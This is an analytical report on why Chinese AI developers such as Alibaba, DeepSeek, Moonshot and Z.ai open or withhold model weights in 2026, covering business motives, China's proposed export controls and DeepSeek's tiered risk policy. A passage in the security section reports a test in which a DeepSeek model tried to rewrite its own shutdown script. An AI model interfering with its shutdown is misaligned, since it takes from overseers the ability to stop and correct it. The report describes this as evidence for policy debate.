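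Alibaba may have opened Qwen3.8-Max but not Qwen4-Max partly because Qwen4-Max had a newer design. It built Qwen3.8-Max by enlarging the already published design of Qwen3.5, so opening that model revealed few new ideas. For Qwen4-Max it redesigned three parts, including the attention mechanism, which relates the words of a text to one another. Opening Qwen4-Max would have revealed more and let other hosts benefit from its lower running costs. But Alibaba published the small Qwen4-35B-A3B less than three weeks later. If that model has the same design, publishing it revealed the new ideas anyway, and the wish to keep the cost advantage is the better explanation.

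Nathan Lambert probably came closest to predicting this pattern. A reader commented on ChinaTalk's April article that the slow move to a mixture of open and closed models would take years. That reader seems to be Lambert, because a later reply praises "Nathan's framing". In mid-2026 he wrote in Interconnects that the supply of open models is "fully dictated by economics". If he is right, economics can explain Alibaba's reversals without any change of principle, and more are likely whenever a competitor's release changes what a closed flagship can earn.

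## Security and state control as reasons to withhold weights

A company may also keep a model's weights private because it considers the model too dangerous to release openly, or because its government doesn't want foreign rivals to have it. Both concerns grew in China during 2026. In October two ministries proposed export controls that would cover some AI models, and in December DeepSeek set conditions for publishing its most capable models.

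### What a developer can no longer control

A developer can withdraw a hosted model at any time. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Moonshot could not switch off Kimi K3 for everyone, because people who already had the weights could keep running and sharing them.

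Downloaded weights also come without the filters that the developer runs around its hosted model, as MiniMax argued about H3. In November the AI safety organisation Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would interfere with its own shutdown. The model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them, ChinaTechNews reports.

Foreign rivals can also use open weights. American companies such as Harvey and Cursor have built products on Moonshot's models, which is mainly a commercial matter. A government may worry more that a foreign army or intelligence service will run a model on its own machines, where nobody in China can see how it is used. Withholding the weights only partly solves this, because foreigners can still use a closed model through its API, though they can't copy it, alter it or use it unobserved.

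These dangers were easier to accept when open models were months behind the best closed ones. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which can find and exploit security holes in software by itself, and at first let only selected American organisations use it. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told the South China Morning Post that as open models approached the abilities of Mythos, Beijing might come to the same conclusion as the US and find them too dangerous to release, especially with open weights (Shen, 2026).

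### The case for publishing anyway

Open weights let outsiders look for faults. Anyone who has them can repeat a test like Concordia's without asking the developer to turn off its filters. DeepSeek makes this argument in its risk policy and adds that defenders also benefit. A company can use a downloaded model to search its own software for security holes without sending the code to anyone, and volunteers can build safety tools around the model.

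Wider access to a model helps defenders, but not enough to offset the risk. An attacker needs to find only one vulnerability, while defenders have to find it first and then get every user to install the fix. Wider access does even less to protect the public from chemical and biological weapons, which software updates can't stop.

China as a country also gains from open models. Webster points out that Qwen and DeepSeek put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, that people who build on it may think better of China, and that some may buy Chinese cloud services. Officials who resent US chip controls might also be pleased to see open models undercut American companies.

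In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) expected the worldwide adoption of Chinese open models to change which countries rely on whose technology. But open weights give Beijing less power over users than a hosted service would, because users can keep running the models they have already downloaded.

Withholding a model's weights protects hardly anyone if people can already download another model that is just as capable of harm. It makes the most difference for the first model to gain a dangerous ability.

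### Beijing's signals from March to July

The Chinese government supported open models while preparing to control them. Its five-year plan of March 2026 included support for open source. Three months earlier, Meinhardt and Nong had written that state support contributed a good deal to the success of Chinese open models but was not the only cause, and that it was not guaranteed to continue.

In May, Chinese legal experts discussed rules for open-source AI. Reuters, citing a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, reported that participants proposed three levels of control. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice. More advanced technology would go through a security review. The most sensitive models would stay off the public internet or be for domestic use only.

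The commerce ministry then met leading technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Three unnamed people told Reuters in early July that the meetings took place over the previous month and covered limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Two of them said the limits might apply to both closed and open models. Officials also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences. They had not settled the scope of the limits, which might apply only to future models or never take effect.

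Two of the sources said Mythos had deeply worried Chinese officials, who feared Washington might use it against China. That fear gives China a reason to want a comparable model of its own, and perhaps to keep it private.

On 17 July Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech calling on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took the speech as a clear endorsement of open weights. Webster noticed that Xi's second point was about risk awareness and making AI secure and controllable, and that the speech ended with a call for better measures against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" also predates large language models, as it comes from China's AI plan of 2017.

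Webster concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two aims. His interpretation is better than the endorsement, because the government was discussing restrictions with companies that same summer. He also pointed out that Beijing can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so officials evidently didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

Unlike many foreign observers, Webster doubts that the Communist Party will restrict open models for fear that dissidents will use them. People in China have to verify their identity to use the platforms that reach large audiences, the models have some political discipline trained into their weights, and the most capable ones need very expensive machines. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to prompt a change of policy. But in the summer, a US–UK government analysis still rated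 recent top Chinese models as significantly behind in offensive cyber ability.

### The October export proposal

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48 of 2026, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of export-controlled technologies. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The draft would ban the export of 14 and require a licence to export the other 26, according to Xinhua.

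The prohibited AI technologies include AI-driven systems that generate and alter malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds two more to the list:

- the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data;
- agents that serve critical information systems, defence or core government work.

The restricted list includes AI-assisted discovery of security holes and some designs for advanced AI chips. A researcher quoted by Global Times said the scheme bans the export of "core" large models and requires a licence for "important" ones.

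The ministry says most of the listed technologies have specific technical thresholds. In its solar section, for example, the draft restricts the engineering of polysilicon plants whose production lines can each make at least 30,000 tonnes a year. Technology below a threshold can still be exported freely. The ministry also says it will remove a technology from the list once it is no longer advanced.

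How a company supplies a restricted model abroad matters a great deal. The table is based on the ministry's explanation as Xinhua published it.

| How foreigners get a restricted model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software service | no export control |
| light version that runs on the user's own device | no export control |
| release as open source | automatic licence |
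| installation on servers abroad | licence needed, automatic in lower-risk cases such as the company's own foreign cloud |
| technology already public through open source or academic papers | no export control |

With an automatic licence, a company can in practice export as soon as it has filed. Publishing weights would therefore take slightly more paperwork than selling API access, but less than a private installation might. Suppose a bank in Singapore wants to run a Chinese developer's restricted model on its own servers. The developer would need a licence that officials might examine to deliver the weights to the bank, but only an automatic licence to publish them for everyone, including the bank.

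This result makes more sense if the ministries wanted to know what leaves the country while still protecting the open releases that had made Chinese AI popular. It would be odd if their aim were to keep the technology from foreigners. The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and also to support open-source development.

The automatic licence presumably applies only to restricted technology, since banned technology cannot be licensed. The ban's reach therefore depends heavily on how officials classify a general model that is also good at cyberattacks. Almost any strong programming model can write some malicious code. A ban on systems built for that purpose would affect few public models, but a ban on any model with the ability could stop the release of most future flagships.

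Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is unusually good at finding and exploiting security holes. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) pointed out that its weights were already available to download while the ministries were proposing these controls. The exemption for public technology should protect those weights, but it wouldn't cover a stronger successor that Z.ai had not yet published.

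The draft was milder than what officials had discussed in the summer. In July they had asked companies whether foreign manufacturers such as TSMC should be barred from making advanced chips to Chinese designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. In October the ministries instead offered automatic licences to Chinese companies that have chips made abroad. They also did not restrict API access, although the July talks had covered closed models. The ministry says it consulted the main companies before writing the draft, so their objections may have had some effect.

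### Registration and the status of the draft

One part of the announcement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register on the commerce ministry's online system before exporting any of the listed technologies. In its published answers, the ministry describes this as a temporary measure that helps it learn what companies want to export and prevent possible risks. According to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), Leonhard Xu of the Berlin consultancy Sinolytics said the requirement applied even to exports already under way, and that an export control is in most cases not a ban.

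DeepSeek and MiniMax complied quickly. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said that both had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for use abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), which reports this, calls it an approval. That overstates it, since companies were asked to register and nothing in the announcement requires them to wait for a decision. Their registration within six days of the announcement suggests that the procedure was not much of an obstacle.

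AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November and were to issue a final version afterwards. The bans and licence requirements do not apply until the revised catalogue takes effect, and the ministries can still change the thresholds or the treatment of open source. Thorbecke, writing in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), thought Beijing was making clear that it could cut off the supply of open models, but was not doing so.

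### DeepSeek's conditions for its own weights

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December. The policy still commits the company to open weights, and its stated purpose is to manage the risks of publishing them while keeping the benefits. The main change is that hosting a model and publishing its weights now need separate approvals. DeepSeek may decide a model is safe enough to offer through its own API, where it has filters in place, and still refuse to release the weights.

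The policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. 新京报's *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026), an article in the Beijing News, lists three questions that DeepSeek asks in each area:

1. What is the model able to do?
2. Is it inclined to do it?
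3. Can the safeguards available for this kind of release bring the risk down to an acceptable level?

A model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so is less dangerous than one that does, so it matters to test for the tendency as well as the ability. If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, it has to repeat the tests with its online filters switched off, because people who download the model will run it without them.

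DeepSeek then compares the candidate with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading closed models, and uses the results to place it in one of three tiers. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) and ChinaTechNews give the conditions below for publishing weights.

| Tier | Candidate's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open model | the usual safety evaluation |
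| L2 | at least equal to the strongest open model, below the leading closed ones | further risk analysis, safeguards, approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | at least equal to the leading closed models | a documented safety margin, approval by the committee |

The safety margin is the gap between the risk that remains after all safeguards and a "red line", the level of risk that DeepSeek won't accept. If the remaining risk is too high, the company can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

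DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each risk area, regardless of the model's overall ranking. A new DeepSeek model that was only the fifth best in the world on general tests but matched the best closed model at breaking into computers would be L3 for cyberattacks, even if it were L1 in the other three areas. DeepSeek could then publish it only with a documented safety margin. This is sensible because a model can be dangerous in one area even if it is weaker in others.

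Because the tiers are relative, a model can move between them without changing. If Moonshot publishes a model that is better at cyberattacks than DeepSeek's L2 candidate, the candidate drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, on the reasoning that publishing it would then add little to what attackers already have. An L3 candidate can likewise drop to L2 once closed models improve. The reasoning is weaker here, because a better closed model in California doesn't make it safer to give attackers in other countries the candidate's weights.

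If every developer used this method, the first to publish a model with a dangerous ability would face the strictest conditions, and the rest could follow more easily. The policy would then depend heavily on how cautious the leading company was. The fixed red lines are meant to prevent this, but they apply only from L2 upwards.

Outsiders will also find it hard to check DeepSeek's decisions. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis for the most capable models. It does promise to state the risks it assessed and its reasons for publishing with each future release. The teams that test models must be independent of those that release them. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's own management and departments, and invites outside experts when it sees a need. 刘 doubts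 that companies will keep safety commitments they wrote themselves when these conflict with their commercial interests.

### Whether security explains the April closures

The order of events counts against pressure from regulators, which AI Productivity listed in early April as one possible reason why so many Chinese companies were withholding weights. Alibaba released the closed Qwen3.5-Omni on 30 March, before the legal roundtable, the ministry's meetings and Xi's speech, and more than six months before the export draft. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, also too late to explain that release.

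Officials could have privately warned companies earlier than anyone reported. The government was certainly watching the industry that month, when the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China. But that order concerned a company's ownership, and Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek all published flagship models in the same month.

The companies' actions after the July talks are stronger evidence than the dates alone. Alibaba and Z.ai both attended the talks, where officials discussed limits on the most advanced models. In August Alibaba published the weights of a Max model for the first time, and Z.ai went ahead with its plan to publish GLM-5.3. Officials had probably not asked them to stop, since it is unlikely that both companies would have felt free to ignore such a request. ByteDance also attended, but it had kept its main models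 closed since long before the talks.

### Whether security explains Qwen4-Max

It is less clear why Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, which it launched on 16 November, the day after the consultation closed. With 2.4 trillion parameters, the model would probably exceed any size threshold the ministries set. Alibaba may have preferred to wait for the final catalogue, particularly because it sells cloud services in many countries and would have a lot to lose from a dispute with the commerce ministry.

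Moonshot's behaviour is the best evidence against this explanation. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after the draft came out and published the weights by 5 November, while the registration rule was in force. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, so any size limit that covered Qwen4-Max would also have covered it. DeepSeek also published the weights of V4.1 Flash within days of the announcement. The draft would have given Alibaba an automatic licence if Qwen4-Max counted as restricted rather than prohibited.

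Alibaba's release of the small Qwen4-35B-A3B in December fits two explanations. A company would publish small models and hold back large ones if it feared a size limit or if it wanted people to pay for its flagship. If the final catalogue confirms automatic licences for open source and Alibaba still keeps its flagship's weights private, uncertainty about the rules will no longer be a plausible reason.

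Fear of misuse explains the decision even less well. Alibaba had filtered the training data to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, and Qwen4-Max trailed Moonshot's K3.1 in command-line programming, which roughly indicates how much a model could help an attacker. Under DeepSeek's method, Qwen4-Max might well have been rated L1 for cyberattacks, and anyone who wanted a dangerous model would have chosen one they could already download. Alibaba's wish to earn money from its flagship fits the facts better, although the unfinished export rules may have made the decision easier.

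Z.ai and Moonshot took safety measures for GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro that changed the timing or content of the releases, but both companies still published the weights. Z.ai has promised the weights of GLM-5.4 without giving a date, and that model will be a harder test of whether it still publishes them.
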